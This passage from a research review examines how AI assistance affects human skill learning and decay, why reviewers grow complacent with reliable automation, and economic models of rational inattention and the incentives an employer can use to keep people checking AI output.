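The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. The 12 in the first three averaged 33%. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

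This experiment shows that people who completed the task with AI often failed to learn from it, at least over an hour or so. Caosun and Aral cite it as evidence that AI use erodes skill, but nobody in the experiment had the skill beforehand, so it isn't evidence of erosion. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, an old system by late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which require less thought about what to ask.

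*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, with records from 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, between 2018 and 2025. Yao could not observe AI use directly, so he looked for possible signs of it: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries. After the release of ChatGPT, users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly. Users one standard deviation higher on this measure gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain.

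Among people who had also qualified for elite contests that ban AI, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. At one of these contests, recent entrants who had shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that scored somewhat higher. Yao's explanation is that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that the qualifying rounds select for the second group. That may be right, but slower improvement is different from decay, and the pattern is an uncertain sign of AI use because a programmer who is simply getting better will also solve more problems on the first attempt.

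### Students with answers and students with hints

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, which would supply answers. Another used the same model, instructed to give hints instead. A third practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

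| Condition | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% higher | No detectable difference |

The students with the ordinary chatbot missed some of the learning that the others got from practice. The tutor seems to have prevented this, though Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that failing to detect a loss does not prove there was none. The tutor also produced no detectable gain, even though the students who used it did more than twice as well during practice. Judged by practice scores alone, both tools would have looked excellent. The trial covered a limited set of mathematics problems and one generation of AI, and it does not show what happens after years of use.

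Fan collects several other trials with similar results. In Liu and colleagues' trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved people's immediate work but left them about 0.4 standard deviations worse when they later worked alone. The harm was mostly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. A single delayed test cannot distinguish weaker learning from faster forgetting, so the gap could reflect either or both.

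Results from logic puzzles point the same way but are weaker. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied the in-game price of AI help. Between the first phase and the last, unaided scores improved by 1.95 for people with no AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The difference between no help and cheap help could easily be chance, since it met only a lenient standard of statistical significance.

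Fan describes some evidence from ordinary studying on a much larger scale, drawn from records of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores on supervised tests of what they remembered then declined, while their unsupervised scores rose. The study was observational, so other changes in those years may have contributed.

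### When people learned more with AI

Other trials found the opposite. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some students access to an AI assistant while they studied, then tested everyone without it. Fan reports a sample of 211 and a gain from AI of 0.27 standard deviations. Part of the gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules on the first test, and excluding them reduced the estimate to as little as 0.15, depending on how the researchers identified rule-breaking. Students who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained the most, while those who had used it to write text lost their advantage once they no longer had access to it.

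In a trial of 968 people by Kumar and colleagues, also included in Fan's review, participants practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation. Because the participants did the work themselves, using more AI did not mean practising less.

Working professionals have sometimes learned from AI as well. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies during live chats. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it. They may have learned good replies from it, although outages are short and people also get better at a job with time. In an experiment Yao describes, Autor and colleagues tested practising patent lawyers without AI after three months in which some had used it and others had not. Senior lawyers who had used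 AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well and more did badly.

Yao cites an older example from chess, where Gaessler and Piezunka found that training with computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the benefit going to weaker players. A chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move.

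AI help can also leave unaided skill roughly unchanged. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background could do data-science work with AI, but not after they lost access to the AI. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton.

These results complicate the first two premises of the loop. Delegation lowers skill if it removes practice without replacing it, but people can also learn from watching a competent system work, or practise more because it gives them feedback. A model in which reliance only reduces practice omits these effects, and its forecast would be very different if it were calibrated to Bastani's chatbot group rather than to the support agents.

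### How quickly unaided skill returns

There is very little direct evidence on how long skills take to recover. None of these studies both found a skill loss from AI and timed the recovery after the AI was taken away. Pedersen and colleagues come closest, but they found no clear loss. They also combined all the colonoscopies done after the AI's removal into one average, which could hide a dip of a few days.

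The pilot studies hint that recent practice matters more than long experience, which is encouraging for anyone who can resume practising. But they compared different pilots and did not retrain anyone. Typists and assembly workers relearned their skills faster than they first learned them, which suggests that professionals would too, but researchers have yet to test this in people who have relied on AI. To do so, they would need to test people before they start using AI, on the day they lose it and repeatedly over the following weeks. The test on the day they lose it would have to be short, to limit relearning during the test.

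The table sets out the main measurements.

| Who | Change in unaided performance | Time span | Type of skill | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (Casner and colleagues) | Hand-flying mostly intact, more problems with navigation and diagnosis | Not measured | Physical and cognitive | Decay of cognitive skill |
| Long-haul pilots (Haslbeck and Hoermann) | Less accurate than short-haul pilots | Not measured | Fine manual control | Decay |
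| Accountants (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues) | Forgot several routine tasks | Over 10 years | Office procedures | Decay |
| Cancer specialists (Ehsan and colleagues) | Some planned more slowly by hand | 9 to 12 months | Treatment planning | Possible decay |
| Polish endoscopists (Budzyń and colleagues) | Detection rate down 6 points | About 3 months | Visual detection | Lower effort or different patients |
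| Norwegian endoscopists (Pedersen and colleagues) | No significant change | About 10 to 17 months between the first and last phases | Visual detection | No clear loss |
| Japanese endoscopists (Okumura and colleagues) | No decline | 3 years | Visual detection | No clear loss |
| Programmers (Shen and Tamkin) | Quiz score 17 points lower | About 1 hour | Concepts and debugging | Never learned |
| School students (Bastani and colleagues) | 17% lower with the chatbot, no detectable change with hints | Practice, then an exam | Mathematics | Never learned |
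| Students (Barcaui) | Test score 11 points lower | 45 days | Factual knowledge | Less learned, perhaps also more forgotten |
| Students (Contractor and Reyes) | 0.27 standard deviations higher, less after a week | 1 week | Study material | Learned more |
| Patent lawyers (Autor and colleagues) | Seniors better, juniors unchanged on average | 3 months | Legal drafting | Some learned from the AI |

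## Why attention fails when automation is nearly always right

The Polish endoscopists may have kept their skill but found fewer adenomas because they made less effort. Psychologists have produced a similar failure in the laboratory in less than an hour, which is far too short a time for a skill to fade.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Complacency* means checking automation less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured its effects in 40 people who used a simple flight simulation on a PC. In the main experiment, participants simultaneously steered to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges for faults.

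*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and the automation fixed most of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. For some participants, the automation fixed the same number of faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

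At first, both groups were about equally good at catching the faults the automation missed. After four blocks, people with the alternating automation were catching more than 80% of them, while people with constant automation continued to catch few. According to the 1993 article, the gap appeared after about 20 minutes of automated control. When the automation then stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

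Lack of skill cannot explain this, because both groups had detected faults well when they monitored the gauges without automation. The problem arose when other work competed for their attention. When the gauges were their only job, people caught the automation's failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

The level of reliability made no difference within the constant group. People whose automation missed seven faults in every block did no better than people whose automation missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form a fixed opinion of a device that always behaves the same way and stop revising it. On this account, predictable automation can make people complacent even if it is not nearly perfect. Both levels of reliability were low by the standards of current AI, though, and the experiment did not test automation that is right 99% of the time.

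### A feedback loop without skill loss

Complacency usually means failing to monitor the machine. People with automation bias may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both and argued that they overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention.

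In their model, the automation's reliability and consistency, the person's workload, and the person's attitudes to technology make someone more or less inclined to stop checking. A person who stops checking looks at less of the underlying information, or looks at it without taking it in. Usually nothing bad happens because the automation was right, so checking seems unnecessary and the person checks even less next time. A failure encourages more checking, but only if somebody notices it.

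This loop can weaken review even if skill stays constant. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They also found that simple practice did not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

Even people who do look are more likely to miss something rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one appeared. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this *prevalence effect* in searches of X-rayed baggage, mammograms, skin lesions and driving scenes. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security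 officers show it too.

The gap was even larger in a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the banned items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

Haste causes some of these misses. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), found that people who rarely saw a target got used to answering "nothing there" quickly, and could often correct their misses when given the chance.

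When someone reviews an AI's work, the errors are the targets. If the AI is right 99% of the time, targets are about as rare as in the hardest condition of Wolfe's experiment. But reading a contract or a program differs from scanning an image, so the effect may not be the same size.

### A higher threshold or a weaker eye

A reviewer can miss more errors either because they need stronger evidence before raising an alarm or because they have become worse at telling good outputs from bad ones. *Signal detection theory* distinguishes these causes using the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good outputs that the reviewer flags.

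d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. *Sensitivity*, d′, is how well the reviewer separates wrong outputs from right ones. The *criterion*, c, is the threshold for raising an alarm, and a higher c means that the reviewer flags less. In these invented examples, a reviewer's catch rate falls from 90% to 61% for three different reasons:

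| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
| Needs stronger evidence to flag an output | 61% | 1% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Has become worse at telling right from wrong | 61% | 39% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Skips about a third of the outputs | 61% | 7% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The catch rate alone is not enough to tell these reviewers apart. A fall in d′ also does not prove that skill has decayed. The last reviewer's d′ falls because they leave some outputs unread, though they judge the rest as well as ever.

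In prevalence experiments, changing how common targets are mostly shifts the threshold. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people found 58% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. False alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 2.3 at the higher prevalence and 2.4 at the lower, while c rises from about 0.9 to 1.5.

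*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. A few individual experiments, including *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, have found some loss of sensitivity, but it was far smaller than the change in threshold.

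The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. People who review AI outputs often don't learn which ones were wrong, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect for them. In some classification experiments without feedback, people shifted the other way and flagged more borderline cases when real cases became rarer.

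A higher threshold can also be sensible. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer in the first row of the table would do best with a c of about 1.8 and catch only about 30% of the errors. If missing an error is much worse than a false alarm, as it is in cancer screening, the best threshold is far lower.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If good automation makes people pay less attention, a better AI might lead to worse decisions. In a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. The right answers depended on the candidates' math test scores, which the recruiters could not see.

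The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI and were less likely to accept its recommendations automatically. The institute says they also made better decisions.

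The difference in accuracy was small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out these figures from the paper's results:

| Help given | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Worse AI | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | about 85% | 74.4% |

The worse AI's advantage was clearer on a measure that took account of the recruiters' confidence, but even that result was only just statistically significant. Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the percentage. One AI was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some", so the wording may have affected how hard people worked.

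Collins's main objection is that recruiters with the better AI would have scored 85% if they had accepted every recommendation. They scored 74%, so they must have overruled it on at least a tenth of the résumés, usually wrongly. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people work less hard when they expect the AI to be good, but poor evidence that working harder would have helped, because these recruiters were poor at spotting the AI's mistakes.

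### How people review AI agents

Reviewing an agent's work is harder to observe than watching gauges, because people can be busy without checking anything that matters. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent error that passed the checks in the remaining two. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

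Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which there was a result. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check that the task did not require. But a targeted check produced evidence that could have exposed the error in only 35 cases, and participants misread that evidence in five of them. In one task, for example, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

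Skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

People seemed more attentive after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, although practice may have contributed.

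The agent made a mistake in four of the six tasks, so the rarity of mistakes cannot explain these misses. People were probably reassured when the agent's work passed the checks. Mitchell and colleagues describe the same shortcut among experienced developers, who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests and that an agent will do what its plan says.

Usage data cover far more people but reveal less about the quality of review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Users may have been rubber-stamping, or nearly all of the requests may have been safe, and Anthropic says that most were probably routine. The company also says that the agent's automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. That suggests manual approval was adding little, though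 Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping.

In earlier Anthropic data, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The figure is above 40% for people with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, which adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for newer users. Experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong, or they may equally be setting harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. These rates don't measure how many errors got through.

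Users miss some errors because they have no fair chance to see them. Passi and Singh (2026) studied the use of agents in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users become complacent and failures are harder to notice. They also point out that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. Paying more attention would not help that person catch errors unless the agent's work became easier to inspect.

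### When checking less is the right choice

One objection to all of this evidence is that people should check a reliable system less. If a tool makes a minor mistake in one report out of a thousand, reading every report closely may not be worth the effort. One participant in the coding experiment said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not justify more effort, which is a fair response to a laboratory exercise. Missing an error therefore does not prove that someone was complacent.

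To distinguish complacency from a sensible decision to check less, researchers need to know how often the AI is wrong, how much harm its errors cause, and how much time and effort checking takes. They also need to plant known errors among correct outputs, record what reviewers actually examine, and test whether reviewers can spot the same errors when they look carefully. They should then raise the error rate or the stakes. Reviewers who had sensibly limited their checking will start to check more, whereas complacent reviewers will carry on as before.

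No study described here does all of this, but some come closer than others. In the flight simulation, people with constant automation did not steer or manage fuel measurably better than the others, so they seem to have gained nothing by neglecting the gauges. Those with the less reliable automation also ignored most of the signs that they needed to intervene, even though it missed seven faults every ten minutes. This looks like real complacency. In the coding experiment, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix a silent error. Someone who knowingly takes a risk to save time should be less sure of the result. By contrast, Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the better AI would have benefited from relying on it more.

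### Different speeds

Attention changes much faster than skill. In the flight simulation, it drifted within about 20 minutes. In the coding experiment, renewed attention after a visible failure may have lasted for only one task. Habits such as automatic approval build up over hundreds of sessions, and skill usually takes months or years to fade.

An organisation can check whether reviewers miss errors through inattention or lack of skill by warning them that the AI has been making mistakes. If their catch rate recovers the same day, they still had the skill. If they look carefully and still miss the errors, they may have lost the skill or never had it. But warnings will not keep attention high for long, and reviewers who skim the AI's work for months also miss the practice that careful review would give them.

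## Review effort as a rational choice

Reviewers will stop checking an AI's work if errors become rare enough, even if their skill stays constant, they know exactly how often the AI is wrong, and they reason correctly. Economic models can show how rare errors must be for this to happen, and why a choice that suits the reviewer may be bad for the employer.

### The simplest rule

The error rate, ε, is the probability that a given AI output is wrong. A check is worth making if:

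ε × (loss that a check prevents when the output is wrong) > (cost of a check)

Suppose a clerk reviews invoices drafted by an AI. Each check takes $5 worth of effort and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $500. Checking a wrong invoice saves $400 on average, so checking pays if more than 1.25% of invoices are wrong. At an error rate of 2%, a check saves $8 on average. At 1%, it saves $4, which is less than the $5 of effort, so the clerk should sign without looking.

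The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. If the company loses the $500 and the clerk risks only $50 worth of trouble with a manager, the clerk will stop checking once the error rate falls below 12.5%. Skill matters too, since a clerk who catches only 40% of errors has half as much reason to check as one who catches 80%.

People who can either accept the AI's answer or work out their own face a similar choice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that a rational person accepts the AI's answer if:

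(AI's accuracy) ≥ (own accuracy) − (cost of effort) / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

If a right answer earns $1, a wrong one costs $1 and working out the answer themselves takes 20 cents' worth of effort, people should accept an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. Doing so involves no bias, though it looks like over-reliance.

### Attention at a price

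The simple rule treats a check as all or nothing, but reviewers can also skim, or read only the riskiest clause. In 2003, the economist Christopher Sims introduced the theory of *rational inattention*, which allows for this. In these models, people can learn whatever they like, as precisely as they like, but the effort required depends on how much information they gain (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021, *Rational Inattention*).

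Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. Before looking at an output, the reviewer's uncertainty about whether it is wrong is:

H = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

The entropy H, which measures the reviewer's uncertainty about whether an output is wrong, is 0.69 nats when half of the outputs are wrong and 0.20 nats when 5% are. The reviewer's effort is λ times the amount by which they expect to reduce H. A tired or rushed reviewer would have a higher λ.

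Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong output and F the loss from rejecting a right one, such as the time spent redoing good work. If L is 3λ and the error rate is 5%, checking an output until certain prevents an average loss of 0.15λ but takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.20λ. A check that thorough is not worth doing, though a partial one might be.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), worked out what the best partial check looks like. The reviewer makes random mistakes, but makes fewer of them when more is at stake. If r is the share of all outputs that the reviewer rejects, then:

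catch rate = r e^(L/λ) / (r e^(L/λ) + 1 − r)

false-alarm rate = r / (r + (1 − r) e^(F/λ))

As the AI improves, r falls, and eventually it reaches zero. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019) found the general condition for ignoring an option altogether. To apply it here, take e to the power of (gain from rejecting)/λ, and average this over right and wrong outputs. Rejecting a wrong output gains L and rejecting a right one loses F, so the reviewer should accept everything unread if:

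ε e^(L/λ) + (1 − ε) e^(−F/λ) ≤ 1

Solving for ε gives the no-attention threshold:

ε* = (1 − e^(−F/λ)) / (e^(L/λ) − e^(−F/λ))

With L/λ = 3 and F/λ = 1, this threshold is (1 − 0.368) / (20.09 − 0.368), or about 3.2%. If the AI's error rate is lower, the reviewer does best to approve everything without looking. If the employer still requires a signature, a perfectly rational reviewer will sign without checking, so the oversight is only nominal.

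Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, derive the same threshold in a slightly different notation. They also find an upper one, which is 64% in this example, above which the reviewer rejects everything unread. Between the two, r = ε / (1 − e^(−F/λ)) − (1 − ε) / (e^(L/λ) − 1), which gives these results:

| AI's error rate | Catch rate | False alarms | Errors that get through, per 1,000 outputs |
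|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88% | 12% | 23 |
| 10% | 72% | 4% | 28 |
| 5% | 38% | 1% | 31 |
| 4% | 21% | 0.5% | 32 |
| 3.2% | 0% | 0% | 32 |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 10 |

Over most of the AI's improvement, as its error rate falls from 20% to 3.2%, more errors get through because the reviewer checks less. In every row down to 3.2%, about 3.2% of the outputs that the reviewer accepts are wrong. The reviewer tolerates that level of risk, so once the AI reaches it unaided, they have no reason to check. The reviewer still benefits from the better AI, since they reject fewer outputs and devote less attention to checking.

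The threshold is very sensitive to the stakes. If L doubles to 6λ, the threshold falls from 3.2% to 0.16%. If λ doubles instead, perhaps because the reviewer has too much to read, the threshold rises to 10%. Blaming reviewers more for holding up good work also discourages checking, and increasing F to 3λ raises the threshold to 4.7%.

These figures depend on the theory's formula for the effort that attention takes. Doubling the loss only halves the threshold under the simple rule, but cuts it to about a twentieth under this formula. Maćkowiak and colleagues consider the formula a reasonable benchmark for repeated decisions where plenty of information is available, which describes much review of AI output. It fits less well when people have to search or count. For instance, telling 49 balls from 51 is harder than telling 10 from 90, but the formula assigns the same effort to both. The threshold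 also exists only if the first moment of attention takes effort. If a quick glance took none, reviewers would always glance, and their attention would shrink towards zero without reaching it.

### The contracting paradox

An employer could try to keep people checking the AI's work by paying them more when the result is right. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) found that this gets more expensive as the AI improves, which they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. Employers usually can't see how carefully someone checks, so they reward correct results, but if the AI is nearly always right, someone who checks nothing still earns nearly every bonus.

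Suppose a check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors. At an error rate of 10%, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 8 percentage points, so the bonus for a correct output must be at least $12.50 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum bonus rises to $125 at an error rate of 1% and to $1,250 at 0.1%. The employer pays this bonus on almost every output, including all those that were correct before review.

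The check may still be well worth making. If a missed error costs the employer $10,000, then at an error rate of 1% each check saves $80 on average for $1 of effort. The employer would still lose money by offering a $125 bonus to get the check done, unless the bonus replaced wages it would have had to pay anyway.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a firm in this position can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a similar effect in investment projects where people and AI do different parts of the work. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker slacks off, so firms must pay more to motivate effort.

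In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version. If workers don't mind risk and their pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/ε, where ε is the error rate. More elaborate rules that reward only correct results, such as a prize for a perfect month, have the same problem, but the proven minimum for them grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/ε. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/ε grows a hundredfold, while its logarithm only triples. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out schemes far cheaper than a simple bonus.

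Both results assume that pay cannot be negative. In the example with an error rate of 0.1%, a $1,250 fine for each missed error would motivate the reviewer as much as the $1,250 bonus, and a careful reviewer would pay it for only one output in 5,000. Few employees would accept such a contract, but professional liability works somewhat like it. The paradox should be worst where reviewers can't be penalized much for missing errors.

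### Small differences and abrupt switches

So far the AI has done all of the work and the reviewer has decided only how closely to look. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, the worker also decides how much to delegate. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. With skill S, AI capability A and delegated share D, the chance of getting a task right is:

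(1 − D) × S + D × [A + (1 − A) × (catch rate) × S]

The catch rate depends on the worker's checking effort and on their checking ability, α, which is separate from S in the model. The worker weighs the effort of working by hand and of checking against their own reward for success. The employer has more to gain from a correct result and bears only part of the burden of that effort.

The table applies the model, with Huang and colleagues' default values, to a worker who gets 75% of tasks right by hand, using one unit of effort on each.

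| Checking ability (α) | AI's accuracy | Worker's best choice | Catch rate | Tasks done right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 65% | Do everything by hand | – | 75% |
| 0.36 | 65% | Delegate everything and check | 35% | 74% |
| 1.00 | 65% | Delegate everything and check | 61% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 65% | Do everything by hand | – | 75% |
| 0.10 | 70% | Delegate everything unchecked | 0% | 70% |

When checking ability rises from 0.35 to 0.36, this worker stops doing the task by hand and delegates all of it. The employer is slightly worse off, because the worker can now save effort by delegating but can't check well enough to make up for the AI's mistakes. A much stronger checker produces better work with the AI than without it. Better AI makes the weakest checker's work worse, because when the AI is 70% accurate, delegating everything and checking nothing becomes attractive.

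The switches are abrupt because the worker's payoff is linear in D. If delegating one more task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is too, so the best D is always 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues find that the sharp switches persist when tasks vary in difficulty and when workers misjudge the AI. Once a worker delegates everything, however, their checking effort falls smoothly to zero as α declines. The model therefore predicts that workers give up manual work suddenly, but that those who have already done so gradually come to approve the AI's output without checking it.

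Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data on a clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases alone and with an AI. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases (45%) when working alone and 15 (39%) when working with the AI. The AI by itself matched them in 14 (37%). Working with the AI took the clinician about a third less time. The model implies from these numbers that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors and would have done better to work alone. But with so few cases, the differences could easily be due to chance. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of how to use the model, not as a test of it.

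The model is also static, so skill and checking ability stay fixed no matter how much the worker delegates. Huang and colleagues list deskilling as a topic for future work.

### Who should have the final say

People have more reason to make an effort when the decision is theirs. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) compares an employer who lets the AI decide with one who lets a person decide. The AI finds the employer's best option with probability A, and the person finds the available options with probability e, which depends on effort. The person's tastes may differ from the employer's. For example, a driver might prefer a route that passes a friend's town.

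If the AI has authority, the person's effort matters only when the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − A. If the person has authority, effort also lets them replace the AI's choice with one they like better. With b as the value of the person's favourite option to them, and β as the fraction of that value they would get from the employer's favourite, the return on effort is:

AI has authority: (1 − A) × b

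Person has authority: (1 − βA) × b

Since β is at most 1, the person works at least as hard when they have authority. In both cases, effort falls as the AI improves.

Suppose A is 0.6, β is 0.5 and the cost of effort rises with its square. The person then finds the options 70% of the time with authority and 40% without it. If the person's favourite option is worth 80% as much to the employer as the best one, the employer gets 74% of the maximum by giving the person authority and 73% by giving it to the AI. The gain from the person's extra effort slightly outweighs the loss from their self-interested choices. If the person's aims were very different from the employer's, the employer would do better to let the AI decide.

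A mediocre AI can leave an employer worse off than having no AI. In the same example, the employer gets 0.80 without AI, but only 0.69 with an AI that has authority and finds the best option 37.5% of the time, because the person makes much less effort. The AI has to find the best option 75% of the time for the employer to get 0.80 again. Athey and colleagues conclude that employers may sometimes want an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or even an "antagonistic" one that recommends options the person dislikes, so that the person works harder to avoid them.

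These results are more relevant to motivating people to find answers themselves than to helping them catch mistakes. In the basic model, the AI either finds the best option or offers nothing, so it makes no confident errors for people to catch. The first bit of effort is also almost no burden, so people in this model always make some effort while the AI is imperfect.

### Errors that reviewers can anticipate

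A less drastic way to keep people attentive is to tell them where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose the AI in the rational-inattention example is wrong 2% of the time, which is below the 3.2% threshold, so the reviewer checks nothing. Now suppose the AI flags a fifth of its outputs as uncertain, and 8% of those are wrong, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 2%, but the flagged outputs are worth checking. The reviewer catches 63% of the errors among them, which is about half of all the AI's errors.

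Boyacı and colleagues find the same effect in their model. Information from a machine can increase a person's effort if it makes a case they would have dismissed seem worth examining. It can also reduce effort by settling the question.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people make less effort when an AI gives a confident prediction. The best policy the study identified automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added very little to the benefit of dividing up the cases. The policy relies on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, because nobody will review the worst mistakes if they are among the confident cases.

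### Paying people to find planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a different solution to the contracting paradox. The employer plants errors in the AI's output on a random fraction ρ of tasks. The employer already knows the right answers to these tasks and pays a bonus for each one the worker gets right. Workers cannot tell which tasks contain planted errors, so they have to treat every task as if it might contain one.

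In the earlier example, a check cost $1 of effort and caught 80% of errors. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks, the bonus for catching one must be $25, because 0.05 × 0.8 × $25 = $1. The employer pays it on 4% of tasks, so the average cost is $1 per task. That cost stays the same whether the AI's real error rate is 1% or 0.1%. The bonus for correct outputs would have cost about $125 per task at the 1% rate and $1,250 at the 0.1% rate.

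Yin and colleagues' theorem is more general. If e is effort, the worker chooses the level at which:

ρ × (value of the bonus to the worker) × (extra catch rate from a little more effort) = (cost of a little more effort)

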